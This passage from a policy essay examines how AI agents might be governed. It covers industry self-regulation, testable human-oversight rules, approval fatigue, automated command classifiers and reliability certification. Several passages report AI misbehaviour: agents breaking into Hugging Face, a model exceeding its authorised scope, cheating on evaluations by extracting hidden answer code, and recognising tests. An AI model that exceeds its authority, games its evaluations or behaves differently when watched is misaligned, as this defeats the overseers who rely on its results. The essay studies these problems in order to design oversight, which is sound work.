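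The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, which weakens the common argument that a company will police itself because a disaster would be expensive. The managers who were rushing did not expect a disaster, but they could see Airbus taking their customers.

### Which conditions hold for AI companies

The two histories differ in five ways that bear on AI companies:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Boeing and the 737 MAX | AI companies in December 2026 |
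|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Strongly | Weakly, since airlines could turn to Airbus | In part |
| Companies gain little by moving faster than rivals | Yes | No | No |
| Checkers work for someone else and see daily operations | Yes | No, Boeing employed them | At Anthropic and OpenAI, within limits |
| Insurers charge more after bad inspections | Yes | No comparable link | Rarely |
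| An informed regulator can stop the work | Yes | It had the power but lacked information | Some power, few published rules |

AI companies suffer somewhat from one another's failures. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its competitors also had to promise safeguards at the White House. But Duball reports that the resulting class action is against OpenAI, and no law requires Anthropic or Google to help pay the damages. A company may even gain customers from a rival's scandal.

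The largest difference between the AI and nuclear power industries is competition. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies, but Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. Utilities with regional monopolies did not face this problem, and they did not have to worry as much that an agreement to slow down would look like a cartel.

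Inspection has improved more than the other conditions. In January, Brundage (2026) warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders had no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims were accurate. METR's team at Anthropic can now see much of what it needs and, unlike Boeing's checkers, does not work for the company. But INPO inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, while a developer that METR is worried about can decline to invite it.

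The possibility of regulation seems to influence the companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". But the Commerce Department's power to withdraw models does not yet support any particular standard, because no published requirements guide its use.

California comes closer to the nuclear arrangement. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This makes a company's own promises enforceable, but the company still writes them. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the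 requirement did not apply to that model and that the wording of the framework, which OpenAI itself had written, was ambiguous.

The fine is also small for companies of this size. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. It also reports new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, which would add two of the things that made INPO effective. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

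Britain has technical expertise but less power. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help developers improve their practices but says it does not seek to impose requirements. In November, the parliamentary inquiry *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed statutory access to models, independent verification and a power to stop dangerous work among the things missing from British rules.

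On balance, AI companies in late 2026 look more like Boeing than like the nuclear utilities, mainly because they compete hard and face no regulator that knows their work well. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI improve on Boeing's arrangement, but they cannot order either company to stop.

### What a finding against a member would show

No AI industry body has yet published a finding that a named member broke its rules, so nobody knows how that member or the others would respond. Suppose the planned Standards Authority opens in 2027 and announces that a member released an agent without a required test. If the member withdraws the agent, loses customers to a rival while it repairs the fault, and stays in the authority, sceptics will have to accept that AI companies can hold themselves to their own rules. Supporters will lose their main argument if the member resigns or the other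 members rewrite the rule so that the agent passes.

Years without findings would be harder to interpret, because they could mean that members obeyed or that nobody looked closely. Outsiders could compare the authority's record with incidents known from victims, journalists and court cases. If such incidents kept appearing and the authority never found a breach, the most likely explanation would be that the authority was lenient.

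INPO could keep its grades private because an insurer and a regulator could act on poor performance. The buyer of an invoice agent has nobody to do this, so the authority would need to publish findings that name the company, the rule and the penalty. Punishing a small developer would prove little, because the developer needs the authority's approval more than the authority needs its membership. A finding against one of the three companies setting up the authority would be a much better test of whether it enforces its rules.

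## Whether human oversight can be tested

Almost every document on AI agents calls for human oversight, but the rules are seldom precise enough for an industry body to punish a member for breaking them. Singapore tells companies to define "significant checkpoints" for human approval, according to its digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. A company could claim to meet either requirement with a clerk who compares every bank account with the supplier's records, or with one who clicks "approve" 1,000 times a day without checking. An assessor can fail a company for the second practice only if the rule states what the clerk has to achieve.

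### Four forms of oversight

People can approve an agent's actions beforehand, supervise the agent while it works, review the results afterwards, or stop it. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who use software agents also do a good deal of preventive work, such as setting limits and planning the task together with the agent. Each of the four forms can appear in a standard as a vague wish or as something an assessor can check. The figures in this table are only examples:

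| Form | Vague wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A person approves significant payments | The bank rejects a first payment to any new account unless a named employee has approved that account and amount |
| Supervision during the work | Staff monitor the agent | When testers make the agent start 20 wrong payments at random times, the person on duty stops at least 18 before the money leaves |
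| Review afterwards | The company regularly reviews the agent's work | Within one working day, a reviewer checks 50 random payments against the invoices and finds nine in ten of the errors that testers planted |
| Power to stop | Operators can shut the agent down | The agent, and any agent it has called, sends no new instruction more than 30 seconds after a halt order |

The power to stop an agent is the easiest to test because it depends mostly on machinery. An assessor with access to the system could time a shutdown to check OpenAI's claim that it can halt a research model within 35 seconds. The rule also has to cover unfinished work. If an operator halts the invoice agent after it has instructed the bank but before it has recorded the payment, the agent may pay the same bill again when it restarts.

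The approval rule in the table is also easy to test, but the test shows only that the bank waits for a person's approval, not that the person would notice a thief's account number. Testing the rules on supervision and review is more expensive because it requires measuring how people perform. A supervisor has to find the error and then react in time, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats finding errors as a separate problem worth studying.

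### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose the invoice agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds approving each one. The approvals would take eight hours and 20 minutes, which is more than a full working day. Thirty seconds is also rather short for opening an invoice, finding the order and comparing two account numbers. If each approval took two minutes, the company would need more than four clerks. One clerk could finish in 50 minutes by spending three seconds on each action, and the records would still show that a person had approved them all.

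The company can save the clerk's attention for the actions that matter by requiring approval only for large payments and new accounts. The clerk might then get 50 requests a day and could spend two minutes on each and finish in under two hours. A standard could limit the number of requests per approver per hour, which an assessor can count from the logs.

The amount of human review an agent needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. At 1,000 tasks a day, that would be 96 extra reviews daily. The paper also cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Many companies are therefore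 already spending staff time on this work, whether or not they measure it.

### What people do when an agent asks

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when the decision was larger.

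Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

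The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most approvals with an automated check that lets its agent work longer. But even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

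Fatigue may also build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would explain both changes, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

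They also found that the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the reviewers had let a queue build up. An assessor who took a long delay as a sign of careful reading would therefore be misled.

People are worse at catching errors that look like success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A clerk makes the same mistake if he only checks that an invoice adds up when the fault is in the account number. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users often don't know their oversight has lapsed, so the clerk's own account of whether he reads the requests would be weak evidence.

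The automation bias that Singapore's framework warns about long predates AI agents. In a 1999 flight simulation by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems that the aid failed to report, while people without the aid missed 3%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). The people with the aid had apparently relied on it instead of checking for themselves. If a company adds an automatic fraud warning to the approval screen, its clerk could therefore miss more of the frauds that trigger no warning.

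jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on AI research, summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving individual actions to supervising the agent, which may be a better use of their time. We can't tell from the figures whether they interrupted at the right moments. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when in a rush, and another said that following the agent too closely defeated the purpose of having one.

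### What a bank examiner could ask to see

In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers payments, so a national bank that used an invoice agent could expect questions based on it. The framework includes an example of how to sort uses of AI into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank gives the agent, and the degree of human oversight, but it need not depend on how advanced the technology is. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

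Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors a bank may consider, including whether it can reverse the agent's actions and how far the agent's permissions extend. Uses with worse potential consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. This risks circular reasoning, because a bank could argue for a lower tier on the grounds that a clerk approves every payment, when nobody has checked whether the clerk catches errors.

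The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who actively monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. It sets no binding threshold for choosing between them. The choice may depend on the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the bank can undo a mistake. For the invoice agent, a bank might reasonably put a person in the loop for new accounts and on the loop for small payments to regular suppliers. The "practical ability" to intervene is the easiest part to test. An examiner could ask the person on the night shift to suspend the agent and check whether she can do it without her manager's password.

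An examiner could also ask for the documents that the framework suggests a bank may keep, including a statement of what the agent may and may not do, which systems it can reach and when a person must review or suspend it. For riskier uses, the bank may also have tested how it would detect a failure, contain it and recover. Internal reports may list incidents and exceptions to controls. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group published a similar list of documents in September, along with questions and risk tiers, for examiners at the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks.

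The OCC's framework contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank therefore cannot fail the framework itself, and an examiner who finds a useless approval process would have to criticise it under the bank's existing duties to manage risk.

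### The AI Act's oversight article

Article 14 of the AI Act will be enforceable, but only for high-risk systems such as the recruitment agent. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The Act names automation bias and requires that overseers can "remain aware" of it. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

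A provider that breaks Article 14 of the Act can face a large fine, but the article mostly describes what people must be able to do, and a recruiter who can override every rejection may never override one. Awareness is an especially weak requirement, because an employer can document it with a training course. The bank framework gives the OCC's examiners more practical questions to ask but attaches no penalty to poor answers. The European standard on oversight, still in development, could make Article 14's requirements easier to test by specifying how many planted errors an overseer has to catch.

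Article 14 already sets one precise requirement for remote biometric identification systems, such as live facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. An assessor can check that two people reviewed each match, but would still need to plant false matches to find out whether the second person does more than agree with the first.

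In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that such policies can do harm. According to the summary in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, low-level oversight mainly produces compliance on paper and shifts blame to whoever clicked "confirm". This is a serious objection to rules that only require a person to be present. It applies less to rules that give overseers a working stop control and the authority to use it, since nobody can test their judgement until they have both.

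### Grading agents by autonomy

Several proposals would grade agents by how independently they work and use the grade to decide what oversight they need. At the second level in the engineer Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a developer hands over a bounded task and stays near enough to interrupt, while the agent supplies evidence of its work, such as passing tests. These levels are useful for describing how people work, but they don't create any duties.

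*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It proposes that an outside body issue an "autonomy certificate" that sets the highest level at which an agent may run with particular tools in a particular setting. A company whose invoice agent was certified for the approver level, for example, could not let it pay bills while a person only observed.

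Car regulation shows how a grade of automation can lead to a precise duty. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car in its motorway lane while the driver does something else. The system must check that the driver is available, and after signalling the driver to take over, it must normally allow at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. An agent standard could similarly require planted-error tests at the approver level and a maximum halting time at the observer level.

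Grading agents on autonomy alone would still misjudge many of them. An agent that sorts mail unsupervised may be harmless, while one that asks before each payment can lose a lot of money if a tired approver misses a mistake. The OCC's approach seems better because it starts with the consequences and treats the level of autonomy as one factor among several. Certificates would also have to lapse when the buyer changes the settings, since switching the user's role from approver to observer may take only a few clicks.

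### Automated monitoring as a substitute

If people approve nearly everything, a company could have another program review commands instead. Claude Code's automated check is a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each command. It checks for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers mostly approved, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

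The classifier blocked 937 commands, 800 of which the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. By that count, also requiring human approval would have raised the number of blocked commands to 943, and 110 would have passed both checks.

Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% under the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. In outside tests, none of 720 attacks with hidden instructions succeeded with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without such safeguards, so that result is mostly due to the models.

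People who want to keep human approval can point to the classifier's misses. Even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to defeat it, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A classifier that looks for destructive commands is not designed to block a payment for goods that arrived broken. Companies that share a classifier would also share its failures, whereas 1,000 clerks are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

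Automation also changes the work that remains for people. When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user then has to judge difficult actions after hours without reviewing any. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, observed that automation leaves people the hardest tasks and takes away their practice.

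For frequent and recognisable dangers, the evidence favours the classifier over a person clicking through requests. For rare and expensive decisions, such as a first payment to a new account, it is still worth having a person check the original invoice for two minutes. A standard could allow for both by requiring a result rather than a method. A design standard such as "A person must approve each payment" could oblige companies to keep a safeguard that barely works. A company could use clerks, software or both to meet a performance standard such as "The controls must stop nine in ten planted bad payments".

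### A trial of an oversight rule

A convincing trial would compare companies that follow an oversight rule with similar companies that don't. Suppose an independent body recruits 60 companies that use AI agents to pay invoices and randomly assigns them to three groups. All use the same automated check. In the first group, that check is the only safeguard. In the second, a clerk also approves every payment, and in the third, a clerk approves only large payments and new accounts.

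The testers would then plant bad payments among the real ones, as Anthropic did with commands, and make sure that no money moved if a clerk approved them. Some should be obvious, and others should have the correct total but the wrong account number. The clerks would know that tests happen but not when. Two bad payments in every 1,000 would be too few for the clerks to come to expect them.

The testers would record how many bad payments each group stopped before the money left, how many good payments it delayed, and how many hours the clerks spent. If the automated check alone stops 89% of bad payments, and the testers want to be fairly sure of detecting a rise to 93%, they need about 800 planted payments in each group. Twenty companies, each with two planted payments a day, would reach that number in 20 working days. The testers would need more in practice, because a careless clerk will miss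 several. They should also continue for at least six months, since the reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed changed their habits over a similar period.

The approval rule works if the second group stops clearly more bad payments than the first and still does so in the sixth month. If the third group does as well as the second, the standard should require approval only for large payments and new accounts. If neither group does better than the automated check alone, the clerks' approvals add nothing that would justify requiring them, even if they are fully recorded.

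## Whether reliability can be certified

A company depends more on its agent's own accuracy when the clerk who approves payments catches fewer mistakes. A certificate could state that accuracy as an error rate, for example fewer than one wrong payment in 1,000. For the certificate to be useful, two laboratories would have to measure about the same rate, and the rate would have to hold in the buyer's accounts department. Current methods could probably achieve this for a narrow, repetitive task such as paying invoices, but they are far from achieving it for open-ended work.

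### The arithmetic of a failure rate

If errors at different steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 99% of such tasks without an error, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

Repeating a task has a similar effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Researchers call this figure pass^8. The chance of at least one success in eight tries, called pass@8, is more than 99.99% for the same agent. A vendor can therefore make the agent look excellent or poor by choosing which figure to advertise.

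A third calculation gives the number of test runs needed. If an agent fails at a rate f, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. So 300 runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, and showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such runs.

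Real failures are rarely independent. They tend to cluster, which changes each figure:

| Calculation | If failures are independent | If failures cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, each 99% reliable | 37% of tasks succeed | More succeed, up to 99% |
| Eight repeats at 90% | 43% chance that all succeed | A higher chance, up to 90% |
| 3,000 clean runs | Failure rate below 0.1% | A weaker bound, perhaps only 3% |

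An agent's errors might cluster, with several on one badly scanned invoice and none on the next fifty. For the same average error rate per step, more than 37% of tasks then finish without errors. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors would finish about 61%. But agents can also get worse as a task goes on. An agent that is 99% reliable per step for the first 50 steps and 98% for the next 50 finishes only 22% of tasks.

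The 90% in the second calculation is often an average of easy and hard cases. If the agent handles half of the invoices correctly every time and the other half correctly 80% of the time, it has about a 58% chance of handling a randomly chosen invoice correctly eight times in a row.

Clustering makes the third calculation less reassuring. Suppose a tester reaches 3,000 runs by trying 100 invoices 30 times each. If the agent treats a given invoice the same way every time, the tester has evidence from only 100 distinct cases, and the bound is 3%.

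A rule that requires a clean record also fails good agents. An agent that averages one mistake per 10,000 payments is ten times better than the requirement, but has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. The standard could instead allow one failure in about 4,750 runs. This gives the same assurance, and that agent would pass 92% of the time. The standard should also limit retakes. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 payments has a 5% chance of passing either test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

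### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well agents perform. METR has skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It gives agents the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

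*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish some tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did less well on some tasks that require judgement. When METR's staff had models design evaluations for them, they considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

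A 50% success threshold is reasonable for measuring what a model can do. Someone using an agent to break into a network can try again after a failure, and five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, will succeed at least once 97% of the time. A company can't rely on retries with an agent that handles invoices, because the money from the failed attempts may be gone.

The time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) notes that METR's 2025 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. An agent that handles payments would need a success rate far above 80%.

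METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curves from METR's early estimates gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and nine seconds for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is clearly the more capable model, so these curves reveal little about high reliability. METR expects the true trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but certifying an agent also requires knowing its actual horizon at the required reliability.

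The 50% figure is imprecise for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a revised estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She also reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

The time horizon, which rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take humans, is good evidence of rapid progress but a poor basis for a pass mark. Some of the uncertainty comes from the human times. METR (2026) had measured these for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 task set and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,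 although the doubling time barely changed. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes.

### Measuring reliability separately

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robust if it copes with faults, new data formats and rephrased instructions. It is predictable if its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

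One score for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so a standard would have to require accuracy as well.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the tools fail.

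Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models find more ways to approach a task. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Newer models also judged their overall chance of success better, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. A company needs that ability to send the doubtful invoices to a clerk.

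This is the best evidence that a buyer cannot infer reliability from a capability score, but the study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another model judged the violations. Models such as GPT-6 Astra came out too late to be included and may do better. Five runs are enough to show that an agent is inconsistent but far too few to certify one, because five runs of a task without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45%.

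An average can also hide the failures that matter most. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity, with a minor violation counting as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. Partly for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A standard for invoice agents could set separate limits for minor and severe failures, for example one late payment in 100 and one payment to a stranger in 10,000.

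Demonstrating the stricter limit would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. The US aviation regulator's target is stricter still, at no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A manufacturer would need about three billion hours of flawless flying to show this by testing alone, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Manufacturers therefore analyse how each part can fail and add independent backups.

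Companies can do something similar with agents. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 100 wrong, and a separate check at the bank stops 99% of wrong payments. If the two fail independently, only one wrong payment in 10,000 gets through. Testers could establish each of those rates with about 300 clean trials, far fewer than the 30,000 needed to establish the combined rate directly. But a forged invoice that gets past the agent may be more likely than other invoices to get past the check too. When testing the check, they should therefore include real payment errors made by agents.

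### Whether two laboratories would agree

Two laboratories testing the same agent can get different results by chance. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 2% and each laboratory tests it on 100 payments. Each has a 13% chance of seeing no failures and a 14% chance of seeing four or more, so one may pass an agent that the other rejects. With 3,000 payments each, both would usually report a failure rate between 1.5% and 2.5%.

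More runs don't help if the laboratories use different methods. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the software that runs the agent, and the judge that scores it. The benchmark's answer key may also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A laboratory that wants to detect one failure in 1,000 needs an answer key with fewer than one error in 1,000 answers.

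The national AI institutes have begun to work on common methods. In July 2025 their international network published its third joint exercise, the first to focus on agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain the work on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute names Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025).

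The participants mainly studied how to test agents, not how well particular agents performed. The exercise is evidence that institutes in several countries can work on the same tests, but it did not establish that they would give the same agent the same grade.

In January 2026, METR partially checked its earlier estimates by re-estimating the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and different testing software. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). This is encouraging, but the intervals were wide and METR produced both sets of results.

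### When the model changes after the test

When a vendor switches to a new model, an agent's failure rate can differ greatly from the one a laboratory measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while its successor did so 0% of the time. A certificate based on the old model would have been badly wrong about the new one, and a buyer could not have known that the change was an improvement without a new test. The 0% result is also hard to interpret without the number of runs, since it would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6% after 50 runs, or 0.06% after 5,000.

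A standard can tie the certificate to an exact version of the model, harness, tools and settings, which the vendor would keep using until a replacement passed the same test. Most of the extra cost of retesting would be computing, because the laboratory already has the invoices and the answers. METR's evaluations, which involve about 1,000 runs, usually take at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to review suspicious results. A payment test with simple right answers should be quicker.

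The rule would sometimes conflict with security, because a vendor should not wait two weeks to replace a model that has a dangerous flaw. The standard could allow an urgent replacement if a person approves every payment until the new version passes. The laboratory should also repeat the test periodically, even when the vendor has changed nothing, because suppliers change their invoice formats and databases move. Rabanser and colleagues recommend such repeats for the same reason.

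### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better during the test than in real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts and prompts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Good test results are harder to trust when a model can recognise a test, although this ability does not prove that the model changes its behaviour.

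Volkswagen exploited the same weakness by programming diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU responded by adding road tests. The equivalent for agents is to put test invoices among real ones, through the same mailbox and in the same formats, and to block the resulting payments at the bank. The tester can then compare the results with those from the laboratory. A large gap would be a reason to refuse the certificate even if the agent had passed the laboratory test.

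A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for some failures than for others. A model that misreads a blurred digit in use will probably misread it in the laboratory too, even if it recognises the test. The danger is greater for conduct that the model can adjust, such as ignoring a spending limit when nobody seems to be monitoring it.

Models can also cheat on a test. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts. Two honest laboratories could therefore publish very different figures for the same runs unless the standard required them to count cheating as failure. Private test questions, like those NIST plans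 to use, would help against memorised answers but would not stop a model from searching the test computer for them.

### When the work differs from the test

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most office work depends on earlier conversations and on knowing how the company does things. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers show the difference. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rates had been 23% and 13% in March, but the researchers had also changed what they delegated. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75%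 of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about 12 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks, while a projection from METR's data gives 26.7 hours, 133 times as long. The exact ratio is uncertain, because Naam had to convert scores on another index into hours and because researchers may delegate some tasks that nobody could complete. But other evidence points the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it sets for employees.

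The best response is to certify agents for a stated kind of work and report failure rates for each type of case. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of typed invoices and 3% of scanned ones. In a test where 5% of the invoices are scans, it would fail about 0.25% of the time. A buyer who receives half its invoices as scans would see a failure rate of about 1.55%, about six times the test result. If the certificate reports the separate rates, the buyer can calculate its own expected rate before signing.

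The buyer could also run the agent on several thousand of its past invoices without letting it pay anything. The accounts department already knows which payments were correct, apart from any errors it never found. This suits work that a company does thousands of times a year. It helps much less with an agent that plans a factory or negotiates a merger, because the company has few past cases and experts may disagree about the right answer.

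### Results that would justify a pass mark

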